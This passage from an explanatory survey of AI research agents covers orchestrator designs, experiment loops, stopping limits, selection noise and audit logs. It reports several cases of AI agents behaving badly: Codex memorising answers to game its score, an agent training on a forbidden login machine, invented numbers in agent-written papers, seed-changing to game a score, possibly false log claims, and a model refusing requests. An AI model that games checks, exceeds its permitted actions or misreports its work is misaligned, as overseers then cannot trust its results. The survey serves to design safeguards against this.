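- The Experiment Runner carries out tests on the devices.
- The Data Analyst calculates statistics from the stored measurements.
- The Network Engineer changes the configuration of the devices.

Each subagent has a fixed set of tools and starts every task with an empty context window. The Scientist must therefore include everything relevant in each task description, including which devices to use, the procedure and the expected output. Subagents return data in a fixed format instead of free prose, which makes omissions easier to notice.

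Two further safeguards don't depend on an agent's judgement. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each program before running it and refuses any that could access forbidden memory or run forever. The system also logs configuration changes and reverses them when a session ends. In one series of experiments, the kernel rejected the agent's second and third designs, so the agent built its later ones on the basic structure of a program that had already passed.

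It is less clear how firmly the system separates the Scientist from the devices. The main text of *IteRate* describes a strict boundary, but an appendix describes a command-line agent that has direct access to device control and is instructed to delegate such work to subagents. If that agent is the Scientist, the boundary depends partly on the agent following this instruction. Lynch and colleagues report that web pages loaded 21% faster than with Minstrel, a widely used algorithm for choosing the speed. They didn't test the same system without the separation, so the result supports the system as a whole but doesn't show that the separation helped.

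Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, divide the work for a different reason. They study how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way between obstacles. When they used a loop similar to Karpathy's autoresearch, it drifted towards small refinements of whatever scored best, but they wanted a system that would test ideas and reject any that proved wrong.

One system has nine narrow roles. One subagent searches the literature, and another proposes the next experiment. A third copies the proposal into a fixed record, a fourth writes the code, and a fifth reviews that code before the orchestrator launches the job. The others manage the job queue, fix failures, record the results and investigate their causes. Different agents therefore choose the experiment, write its code and approve that code.

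A few of the subagents may consult a separate program called kkanbu about research direction, at four fixed points. It contains 54 linked statements about one researcher's views on what makes good research, such as a preference for understanding why something works over getting a high score. The agents still choose the next step, but the researcher's recorded views influence their choice.

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system with and without kkanbu on eleven lines of research. The system rejected its own hypotheses in 20 of 27 completed experiments with kkanbu and 19 of 27 without it, and an audit found no violations of the experimental rules in either version. The version without kkanbu trained the best policy (the program that steers the robot), which scored 90.96 on a 100-point scale of navigation success, against 88.48 for the best policy trained with kkanbu.

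The version with kkanbu explored more widely. Only this version tried adjusting a finished policy at the time of use, which raised one policy's score from 87.54 to 92.43. It also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without kkanbu, the agents in each line couldn't see what the others had learned, so seven lines separately identified the same flaw in their shared training data before one of them fixed it.

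The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the structure of roles and records is enough to prevent drift, because both versions had that structure. The only evidence of what happens without it comes from the earlier loop, which wasn't part of the comparison. A different researcher ran each version, so differences between the two may partly reflect the researchers. The roles also depend on prompts, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge are not a provable guarantee, so a subagent could act outside its role if its tools allow it.

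### How well models manage a team

All these designs assume that the orchestrator can delegate well. Xiong and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2026 with 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The scenarios contain 258 rounds of questions, and new or replacement files change the correct answers before some rounds.

The orchestrator can read only text and open only part of the workspace, so it has to delegate. It can start subagents that handle text, pictures and video, or sound, and it decides which tools and folders each one gets. Every orchestrator uses the same small, fixed set of subagent models, so differences in the results should come mainly from the orchestrator. Programs check the answers, without a model judge.

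The overall score is the share of rounds passed multiplied by the average of four measures of management:

- the share of granted tools that a subagent used
- the share of granted files that it opened
- whether read-only subagents were free of tools that change files
- whether the orchestrator chose the right kind of subagent for pictures, video and sound

Claude Fable 5, for example, passed 74.4% of the rounds and averaged 80.6% on the four measures, which gives an overall score of 60.0%. The table shows six of the twelve models:

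| Orchestrator | Rounds passed | Granted files opened | Overall score | Scripted workflows run | Cost of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 60.0% | 94 | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 68 | $23.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 40.8% | 49.7% | 13 | $19.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 36.6% | 49.6% | 112 | $20.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% | 78 | $1.70 |
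| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 11.7% | 15.3% | 8 | $0.80 |

(Fable 5's result is partly that of Claude Opus 4.8, which took over 124 times when Fable refused a request.)

All but the weakest model were good at choosing the right kind of subagent and at keeping read-only subagents read-only. They were much worse at limiting access, and no model's subagents opened even half of the files they were allowed to. This measure is a little harsh, since an agent that searches a folder needs access to files it may never open. But Xiong and colleagues also found that the extra access, which increased the damage a misbehaving subagent could do, didn't lead to more correct answers.

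Orchestrators also made mistakes when combining results. Some relied on a faulty transcript instead of having a subagent examine the original recording or picture. Others acknowledged a correction in conversation but left it out of the finished document. Almost no model got every round right in any scenario, which is concerning for research projects because later steps build on earlier ones.

The number of scripted workflows a model ran was barely related to its success. GPT-5.4 ran 13 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran 112, yet their overall scores are almost identical. This doesn't establish whether scripts help, because the models chose when to use them. Each model also ran the benchmark only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. And because the benchmark makes delegation necessary, it can't show whether a team would do better than one agent that could read everything.

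An orchestrator tends to grant too much permission, so the researcher setting up a project should set the limits herself, in the harness, before the work starts.

### Dividing up the 1,000-item test

The researcher could split the test into twenty subjects with fifty items each, and have a script run the same four roles for every subject:

| Role | What it receives | What it may change | What it returns |
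|---|---|---|---|
| Source finder | The subject and the rules for acceptable sources | Its own folder of saved passages | A list of facts, and any on which sources disagree |
| Item writer | The facts, the passages and the acceptance rule | One file of items for its subject | The number of items written, and facts it could not use |
| Checker | The items and the passages, but not the writer's notes | A separate file of verdicts | Rejected and doubtful items, with reasons |
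| Trial runner | The accepted items and access to the chatbot | The file of replies | Counts, and items that the chatbot got wrong at the outset |

An orchestrator model oversees the script. It reads the exceptions, decides which subjects need another round and reports to the researcher. It can't edit the acceptance rule or the items. None of the agents can open the hundred conversations that people have scored by hand.

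Separate files prevent the writers from overwriting each other. An ordinary program merges the twenty files and removes exact duplicates, and another subagent looks for questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The checker compares each answer with the saved passage instead of relying on memory, which protects against errors it might share with the writer. This doesn't help if the passage is out of date, so the rules for sources should include a date limit.

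The lists of exceptions in the last column are easy to leave out, but they matter most for the forty items on which two reference works disagree. A source finder told only to return fifty facts will probably drop the disputed ones and find others, and the orchestrator then has no record of the disagreements. If the required format includes a list of disagreements, with the passages from both works, the orchestrator at least has the information it needs to ask her about them.

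## The experiment loop and its limits

The work in each of those roles is repetitive. An item writer drafts a question, the checker rejects it, and the writer tries again. An agent that trains models also makes repeated attempts, but it may wait hours to find out whether one worked.

### The loop as an algorithm

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had an agent design an image-recognition network at University College Dublin. The loop it followed comes down to eight steps:

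1. Read the log of earlier attempts.
2. Propose one change, with a reason to expect that it will help.
3. Make the change and check that it fits the budget.
4. Record the change and the reason in the log.
5. Run the experiment.
6. Measure the result and add it to the log.
7. Keep the change if the result beats the best so far. Otherwise undo it.
8. Go back to step 1.

The agent makes one change at a time because a rise in accuracy after two changes could come from either. As a result, it will never find two changes that help only in combination. It also writes down its reason for each change before the run, so it can't fit the reason to the result afterwards.

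These steps include no stopping condition, and *Agentic-imodels* (2026) deliberately doesn't add one. The prompt instructs the agent to keep going, the software sends "Continue." whenever the agent stops, and the user ends the search when it has run long enough, typically after 50 to 200 iterations. Other systems set iteration limits in advance.

### Kinds of limit

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, give Claude Code a published paper with its program and have it look for a better method. Clinicians describe a medical-imaging model in ordinary language, and Claude Code builds and tunes it, in the system of Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*. Teams of agents share their results without an orchestrator in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026). A smaller project is *Autoresearch, Claude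 and Constrained Optimization* (Smith, 2026), in which Claude Code spent ten rounds improving a file-compression program, at about $4 a round. These four and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* limit different things:

| What the limit caps | Setting | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's turns on one task | 30 | Miyai and colleagues |
| Time for one run | 30 minutes | Zhao and colleagues |
| | 300 seconds per file | Smith |
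| Attempts in one stage | 12 to get a working program, 50 to beat the original method | Miyai and colleagues |
| Experiments without improvement | About 15, then stop | *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* |
| | 10, for example, then discuss new directions | Gao and colleagues |
| Total budget | 30 runs, or about 30 GPU-hours | Zhao and colleagues |
| | 30 experiments or one hour | *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* |

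A cap on turns ends a long struggle with a single bug. A cap on time ends a run that has hung, and Zhao and colleagues count any run that exceeds it as a failed attempt. The total budget matters even if every run looks reasonable by itself. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, so 30 half-hour runs on two processors use 30.)

A researcher who caps consecutive failures is betting that, once the search reaches the cap, the remaining ideas aren't worth trying. If one change in ten still helps, the next ten will all fail about 35% of the time, and the next 15 about 21% of the time. A cap of ten will therefore end a fair number of searches that could still have found improvements.

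Agents can also stop too early. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report. A program outside the agent stopped one run from ending on a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, the version the agent started from. The program also prolonged another run, which still ended with the baseline as its answer, so the extra work didn't produce a false discovery. Zhao and colleagues let their agent finish early, but only after 15 runs.

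Running more experiments helps less if the agent chooses them badly. *Rehearse* (2026) covers 4,000 training runs in three loops and reports that agents became less accurate late in a loop at judging which changes would help, though they kept making these judgements. When they compared candidate changes with records of similar past attempts before choosing one, they reached better final results with the same number of runs.

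### Limits in prompts and limits in code

A limit in a prompt works only if the agent follows it. The Dublin agent worked on a shared cluster, where people log in through one machine and submit heavy jobs to others through a scheduler. Its instructions prohibited training on the login machine, but it tried to at least once, so the team added a script that rejects any training command issued outside the scheduler.

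Miyai and colleagues enforce their limits in code from the start. Their agent may read and edit files but not run Python. When it finishes editing, the surrounding system runs the program and counts the trial, so the agent can't run extra trials. Smith put the 300-second limit in the script that measures the compression, mainly to catch infinite loops.

Code can enforce limits that are easy to measure, such as ending a run after 30 minutes, but it can't easily detect that the agent's last five ideas were the same idea. Limits that require this kind of judgment, such as "stop when you have only minor variations left", have to go in the prompt. Telling the agent about the limits that code enforces also helps, because an agent that doesn't know it has an hour may start a two-hour run. Whether the agent should stop, change direction or ask a person when it reaches a limit is a separate decision.

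### Retrying until something works

Retries are valuable when success is easy to recognise. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that four attempts all fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so at least one succeeds 76% of the time. With eight attempts, this rises to 94%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

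Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same model makes them all and may misunderstand the problem in the same way each time. If the agent can't fix half of all bugs and fixes the other half 60% of the time per attempt, its average success rate per attempt is still 30%, but four attempts succeed only 49% of the time, and eight attempts 50%. After four failures, there is a 97% chance that the bug is one it can't fix, and a fifth attempt has less than a 2% chance of working. A low cap on attempts makes sense in this case, whereas with independent attempts the fifth would be as likely to work as the first.

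Retries also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 30% of the drafts for the 1,000-item test are good and the checker approves all of them, but it also approves 10% of the bad drafts. One attempt at each of 100 places in the test fills 37 of them, seven with bad items. If the writer keeps trying until every place is full, about 19 of the 100 items are bad, although the checker's error rate hasn't changed and the test looks finished.

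### Picking the best of many scores

The problem is worse when the agent uses a noisy score to decide what to keep. A researcher building the test might have people score an extra hundred conversations, which the agent can use to improve the model judge's instructions. If the judge's true rate of agreement with people is 85%, the rate measured on those hundred conversations will typically be off by three or four points in either direction (the standard deviation is 3.6).

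The agent now tries 30 rewordings, none of which has any effect. It keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best of 30 lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the true value on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The agent would report agreement of about 92% after 30 rewordings, or 94% after 100, for a judge that is still at 85%. (Because every rewording faces the same hundred conversations, their errors will partly coincide, which makes the overstatement smaller than this.)

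An experiment log can look convincing even when none of the changes helped. If scores differ only by chance, the *n*th score in a series has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far. An agent that measures the original once, tries 30 useless changes and keeps each one that sets a new high score will therefore keep about three. The log will show each of these as an improvement on the version before it.

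Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in real loops. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four versions, scored them on a small set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Every round used the same items. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 items not used for selection. With a selection set of 16 items, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other 600. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

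Most of the proposals did harm. The first rewrite often improved on the original one-sentence instructions, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. Harmful changes make selection errors more serious, because they get through only when noise makes them look better than they are. A change that lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the noise will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain averages about half a standard deviation.

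A lucky score may also make the loop reject real improvements, because later versions have to beat a score inflated by luck. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but couldn't isolate the cause. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. Most of the models were small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, although the overstatement also appeared with a newer model that started from competent instructions.

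### Repeated runs and held-out data

Luck affects a score in two ways that need different remedies. The first is randomness in the run itself. Training a network usually begins from random values that depend on a number called the seed, so the same program can score differently with another seed. Averaging the scores from several seeds reduces this noise. Averaging four runs halves it, but a budget of 100 runs then covers only 25 changes.

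Repeating only the runs that seem to have succeeded takes less compute. Gao and colleagues first measure how much the score varies between seeds. They accept a gain of more than two noise units immediately, but a smaller one has to hold up on a second seed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) is stricter, crediting an improvement only if the rerun results beat the baseline by at least two noise units and meet the safety requirement on every seed.

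A longer search makes it more likely that a useless change will look like an improvement by chance. If a noise unit is one standard deviation of the measured gain, a useless change gains more than two noise units about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 50% among 30 useless changes and 90% among 100. Testing a selected change on fresh runs removes the luck that got it selected. Those runs have to use seeds the agent didn't choose because, according to Zhang and colleagues, changing the seed is a known way to game a single score.

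The other source of luck is the choice of items. Running the judge again on the same hundred conversations won't show whether its instructions just happen to suit them. To find out, the researcher can run the judge on the hundred that she kept from the agent. If the judge agrees with people on 92 of the first hundred and 86 of the held-out ones, she should report 86%. She can do this only once, because if she tells the agent the result and lets it try again, the held-out conversations become part of the loop.

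Even a hundred unused items give only a rough estimate of the gain. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points. A test with that much error can expose a false gain of 15 points, but not one of three.

Gains from the loop can hold up on data the agent has not seen. Zhao and colleagues withheld a test set from their agent and compared the first and final models on it for six straightforward tasks. The main measure improved significantly in five. In telling melanoma from harmless moles, for example, the share of melanomas detected rose from 60% to 91% at the same false-alarm rate. The test gains were not always as large as those measured in the loop. In a wrist-fracture task, the score that guided the agent rose by 0.292, while the test score rose by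 0.057. Selection could explain part of that gap, but the two gains may have been measured from different baselines.

### Ten weeks in Dublin

In an August 2026 study, Safdar and Saadeldin followed one agent through about 100 experiments. A vision transformer usually recognises pictures by comparing parts of the picture with each other. The agent had to design one that compares only channels, the features the network computes across the whole picture. Most published recipes are for the usual kind, so the agent couldn't just copy one.

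The work took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. Half of the substantial runs finished within about two and a half hours, but the longest took six days. The agent ran one experiment at a time, and training and waiting in the queue took up about 90% of the ten weeks.

| Phase | Pictures | Experiments | Changes kept | Accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | H1–H42 | 36% | 69.67% to 95.10% |
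| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to research papers | H43–H67 | 38% | 95.10% to 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | P2-H1–P2-H32 | 32% | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | H3-1–H3-18 | 12% | 77.65% to 77.91% |

People intervened nine times, according to the study's record:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Issued the brief, with the question, the constraints, the budget and the loop |
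| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking the queue |
| Before phase 1b | Gave it access to research papers, required it to ground its ideas in them and allowed changes to the code |
| Before phase 2 | Allowed a larger network, set a harder dataset and told it to retune the training |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas |
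| During phase 2 | Made it read the whole log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold structural ideas and suggested five directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K |
| End | Stopped the programme |

Safdar and Saadeldin describe all nine as strategic and credit the agent with every tactical decision. The record understates the help the agent had, since someone also watched over it for one or two hours a day during active phases, and the team wrote scripts to fix problems such as the agent mistaking queued jobs for running ones. The five suggested directions also come close to choosing the next step, because the agent later tried a version of each.

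The agent's first change, adding a feedforward layer, accounts for 21.41 of the 26.92 points it gained on CIFAR-10, or about 80%. A feedforward layer is a small network that processes the output of each comparison. Transformers normally have such layers, so the gain was this big largely because the starting design was weak.

Progress soon slowed. The agent kept nine of its first 13 changes, but only six of the next 29, with an average gain of 0.17 points. It kept proposing plausible adjustments and didn't detect that it had reached a plateau. A limit on consecutive failures might not have helped, because the occasional tiny success would have reset the count. The longest run of failures in this phase was 12, so a limit of 15 would never have taken effect, though a limit of ten would have ended the phase after experiment 40.

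Some of those successes were probably noise. One kept change gained 0.01 points, or one picture in a set of 10,000, the usual size for CIFAR-10. The agent didn't repeat each accepted run with other seeds, and it chose all its changes using the same set of pictures. The 21-point gain is far too large to be luck, but the gains of 0.03 or 0.04 points could easily be. The agent also applied the rule inconsistently. It later discarded another change that gained 0.01 points, and a gain of 2.77 points in phase 2 is also marked as discarded.

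The study's main claim is that the keep-or-discard rule made the agent greedy, meaning that it always took the next small improvement. Because it kept only one current best design, the agent couldn't develop two designs side by side, return to an earlier version, or combine two changes that had each failed alone. It could therefore get stuck on a design that no small change would improve, even if a better one existed.

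The keep-or-discard rule explains why the agent never went back, but it doesn't fully explain why its steps were so small. The rule would have accepted a radical redesign just as readily if it had scored better. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that the share of experiments with code changes rose from 5% to 76% between phases 1 and 1b, although the model stayed the same. The rule also stayed the same, but the agent gained access to papers and received new instructions that allowed code changes and asked for ideas grounded in the literature. The increase is therefore good evidence that instructions shape an agent's proposals, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the rule.

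They attribute some of the caution to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes for several rounds, even when its instructions encouraged another bold idea. In phase 3 it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" but then proposed another variation on the same design.

All of this comes from one run of one agent on one problem, without controls. No person worked on the same problem for comparison, and no second agent tried a different acceptance rule. A repeat with the same agent might have found another design or plateaued at a different point. Other work offers some support for the idea that how the search is organised matters. When Gao and colleagues started from an already strong language-model training program, a single agent running Karpathy's autoresearch found no improvements in 100 experiments, while their teams of agents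 found seven. Both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Claude Code and Codex on the same loop

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, from July 2026, covers three runs each of Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, using GPT-5.5. Each agent had to write a program that reads a faulty automatic transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identifies the verses and splits the transcript between them. If the recording isn't a recitation, the program should reject it. The data came from 258 recordings, only four of which were not recitations. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

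In the first study, the researchers scored the agents on the same recordings they worked with. The second kept 107 of the recordings as held-out data:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **First study:** experiments per run | 12–13 | 16–30 |
| Changes discarded per run | 2–4 | 1–6 |
| Best score | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 | 19–41 |
| **Second study:** experiments per run | 7–12 | 8–22 |
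| Score on the agent's own data | 0.044–0.098 | 0.008–0.045 |
| Score on held-out data | 0.080–0.153 | 0.079–0.588 |
| The same, without errors in rejecting recordings | 0.080–0.153 | 0.079–0.088 |

No run in the first study had more than six failures, so the limit of about 15 was never reached. Claude Code stopped well before its limit of 30 experiments, and at its reported pace of 95 to 180 seconds per experiment, it had used no more than about 40 minutes of its hour. It had decided that the remaining errors weren't worth pursuing, and nothing in the loop required it to continue.

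Codex's scores in the first study were about ten times better than Claude Code's, partly because it had memorised answers. One of its programs contained a rule that matched a single garbled transcript to the correct verse. The report the agents received after each experiment printed the expected verses for every mistake, so the answers were easy to copy. After 13 experiments, roughly where Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044.

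For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the report, told both agents about the held-out data and isolated the runs from each other. None of the new programs contained memorised verse numbers. The researchers made all these changes at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

Codex's programs identified and split verses in new recordings more accurately and consistently than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although the researchers had expected Codex's to do badly. Codex's one bad overall score, 0.588, came from mistakenly accepting a recording that wasn't a recitation. The held-out data contained only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the score. Claude Code made no such mistake, but two recordings are too few to tell whether it is more reliable at rejecting non-recitations.

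Codex did better than Claude Code, but three runs per agent are too few to tell whether this was because it searched for longer or because of other differences between the two. Two of Codex's runs used 20 and 22 experiments, but the third used eight and made almost as few errors in identifying and splitting verses. Claude Code's best run matched them with 12.

The best program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built system it has since replaced. The researchers chose it from several programs by their scores on those same recordings, so 0.079 probably overstates a little how well it would do on new ones. The gap between the two systems is much too wide for this to change which one is better.

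## The iteration log

The Dublin agent relied on its iteration log to choose each new experiment. People also need the log to find out what the agent did in those ten weeks.

### Memory and evidence

The agent uses the log as memory. An agent building the 1,000-item test may have already tried shorter objections and found that they made no difference. If the harness then clears or compacts the context window, that result may be lost, and without a log the agent may try them again.

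Someone who didn't see the run uses the iteration log as evidence that the reported result is real. The log needs to include failures as well as successes, because a reader can't judge a high score without knowing how many attempts it took.

A log that suits the agent tends to be bad for a person checking its work, and vice versa. The agent needs a short synthesis because every line takes up space in its context window. It may only need to remember that rewording the objections doesn't help, but a person can't check that conclusion without a record of the six attempts behind it.

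*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. After each run, the system extracts lessons from failures and corrections and gives each one a severity *s* between 0 and 1. When a new run begins, a lesson that is *t* days old has the weight *s* × 0.5^(*t*/30), which halves every 30 days. This makes sense for memory, because an old lesson may concern a bug that someone has since fixed. In a test on ten topics, removing the lessons lowered the average quality of the papers from 5.62 to 5.14 out of 10 and left one topic unfinished, though a difference that small could be chance.

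A record like this would be useless as evidence. If a reader asks about item 612 a year after the test is released, the weight of a lesson about that item will have fallen to about 0.0002.

The simplest solution is to keep two files. One is the full log, which the agent only adds to. The other is a short summary, which the agent may rewrite freely as long as it cites the number of the log entry behind each statement. The Dublin team ended up with a similar setup when it added a summary document to the log.

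### Log, transcript and version history

The agent's log is one of three records that a project usually leaves behind:

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration log | The agent, ideally with scores added by code | Each attempt, with the reason, result and decision | Anything the agent omitted or got wrong |
| Transcript | The harness | Messages, tool calls and their output | Steps inside a program that printed nothing |
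| Version history | Git, whenever the agent or a script saves a version | The exact contents of the files at that moment | Attempts that the agent undid before saving, and which version produced which result |

Suppose the log contains the line "checked all 50 astronomy items against their sources". The transcript shows which sources the agent opened. If it opened only 12, the line is false, even if the agent wrote it in good faith after a compaction. The version history shows which items changed after the supposed check.

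The transcript is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it, because the agent's explanations are text the model wrote, whether they appear in the transcript or the log.

Saved code doesn't prove that a published number came from that code. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) finds this gap in the badges for shared code awarded at conferences of the ACM, a professional society for computing. Volunteers check that the code is complete and can produce results, but not that it produced the particular numbers in the paper. An author could therefore submit working code and report numbers from a luckier run. Volunteers would often have nothing to check, because only 40% of the papers in a cited study by Olszewski and colleagues came with code or other materials. Of those, 44% ran successfully, which is about 18% of all the papers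 in the study.

### A sample entry

A log entry has to identify the exact version of each file behind its result. The following entry comes from the work on the model judge in the 1,000-item test. The agent has a hundred conversations scored by people, and its acceptance rule is to keep a rewording only if the judge agrees with people on at least five more of them.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
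|---|---|---|
| Attempt and time | Attempt 14, started 14:05, finished 14:11 | Code |
| Reason | The judge disagreed with people on 15 conversations in attempt 13. In nine of them the chatbot hedged, and the instructions don't explain how to score a hedge. | Agent, before the run |
| Exact change | Added to judge_prompt.txt: "A reply that repeats the original answer counts as holding firm, even if it admits doubt." | Agent, before the run |
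| Expected result | Agreement rises from 85 to between 90 and 94 | Agent, before the run |
| Command | python score_judge.py --prompt judge_prompt.txt --data tuning_100.jsonl | Code |
| Measured result | Agreement on 88. Five of the nine hedged replies now agree, but two other replies no longer do. | Code |
| Decision | Discard, because a gain of three is below the required five. The new sentence seems to confuse the judge when a reply gives both answers. | Agent, after the run |
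| Files and checksums | judge_prompt.txt a3f1…9c; tuning_100.jsonl 77be…02; results_014.json e05d…41 | Code |

A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents. If even one character changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. If tuning_100.jsonl had a different checksum in attempt 13, the researcher would know that the scores of 85 and 88 came from different data. Checksums only protect against tampering if the agent can't edit the log. Otherwise, the agent could change a file and then update its checksum in the log.

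The expected result is the field people are most likely to leave out. If the agent wrote it after seeing the result, it could claim that it had hoped for a small gain and got one. The range recorded beforehand in the entry shows that the agent's explanation was only partly right. Over many runs, expected results also help show whether the agent understands why the score is moving. If 25 of 30 results fall outside the range it predicted, it probably doesn't, even if the score has gone up.

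An agent can write any timestamp in a text file, so code should ensure that the log entry comes before the run. The script that starts a run could require the agent to fill in the reason, the change and the expected result first.

Code should record the score as well. An agent copying a number can misread it, take it from the wrong run or write one that no run produced. Miyai and colleagues had a program convert the results of ablation studies (experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to see what it contributes) directly into tables for the paper, which significantly reduced copying errors.

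### A registry of measured numbers

AutoResearchClaw extends this protection from the log to the finished paper with a registry, a list of every value that the experiments produced. It works as follows:

1. The experiment's code reports its measurements through a small program that it can use but not change. The network is off during the run, so the code can't download ready-made results.
2. The system saves the measurements in the registry. For each condition, meaning each version of the experiment under comparison, it stores the average, the standard deviation and the result for every seed.
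3. The system builds tables from the registry and gives them to the agent that writes the paper. This agent can read the registry but can't modify it.
4. When the draft is ready, a program extracts every numerical claim and looks for it under the condition that the claim is about. A score measured for one method therefore can't support a claim about another.
5. If a number in the abstract, the experiments section or the results section has no match, the system rejects the draft. Elsewhere it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

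Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten topics with and without this check, running each topic three times and keeping the best paper. With the check, three of the ten papers scored at least 5 out of 10, which counted as acceptance. Without it, five did, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The check made the system look worse by removing papers that had scored well partly because of invented numbers.

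The registry can't detect meaningless measurements. On one topic, the system compared eight strategies for cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data. All eight gave identical results, with a bias of zero. The zeros were real measurements, so the paper passed the check, although it had nothing to compare. On the same topic, a version with human guidance got results that differed. The system's instructions for writing experiments include a pilot run with a warning if every condition scores the same, but that evidently wasn't enough here.

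The registry also can't check claims without numbers. In a report on the 1,000-item test, it would catch a reported reversal rate of 14% if the measured rate was 12%, but not the sentence "the chatbot gives way because it wants to please the user".

### Beliefs that cite their evidence

The other mechanism protects the agent's memory. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose training data for small language models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. A run has five rounds. In each round, the agent chooses data, and the harness trains a model on it and returns a score for each subject.

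The agent keeps its beliefs about what works in a notes file, and each belief has a tag that gives its basis:

- "prior" means that the agent believes it but no round has tested it yet.
- "r2:finance+6.3,medical-2.1" means that it rests on round 2, in which the finance score rose by 6.3 points and the medical score fell by 2.1.
- "retired:r4" means that the agent gave it up in round 4. The agent moves the belief to a separate section and explains what proved it wrong.

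The harness compares the cited score changes with its own records and rejects the round if they don't match. Active beliefs can take up at most 8,000 tokens. Retired beliefs don't count toward this limit, so the agent makes room by retiring beliefs it no longer holds.

The plan for each round is in a different file. It lists the steps the agent will take, the beliefs behind each step and the expected change in the scores, such as "+2 to +4" for one subject. The agent can't acquire new data until the plan exists and every belief cited in it is active. According to the instructions, the plan is the round's audit record and won't be included in the next round's feedback. To have its expectations and reasons available later, the agent has to record them in its notes, which are kept in a separate file.

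The notes on finance from one run of Claude Code with Opus 5 show how a belief develops. The agent first expected examples of economic reasoning to help most. After round 1, it credited a four-point gain to worked solutions to economics questions with ten answer options, so it used more of them in round 2. The score was again higher than the starting model's, but the model ran out of space on 29% of its answers. The agent noted that shorter solutions should help, and in round 3 it selected solutions of at most 8,000 characters. The share of cut-off answers fell to 21%, and the score rose again.

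The tags can mislead even though each number in them is accurate. They list gains for finance of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5 points over three rounds, which add up to ten, but the same notes show that accuracy rose only six points, from 19% to 25%. The totals differ because the 3.5 is measured against the starting model and the 2.5 against the previous round. The last gain is also only five more correct answers out of 200, which could easily be luck. The harness can confirm that the agent copied a score change correctly, but not that the data caused the change.

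The harness also keeps records that the agent doesn't write. The records from one round with Codex show that the agent chose 25,908 training examples without opening any of them in full.

### What finished papers hide

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared what reviewers conclude from a paper alone with what they conclude when they can also see the code and results. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics in computer science. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total. With only brief guidelines, the agents chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers.

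Every paper went through three kinds of review:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, scored the paper alone on the 0-to-10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.
- Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each scored every paper on the same scale with access to the code, logs and results, which they could read but not change.
- Two of the study's authors examined each paper together and compared its claims with the files.

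| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
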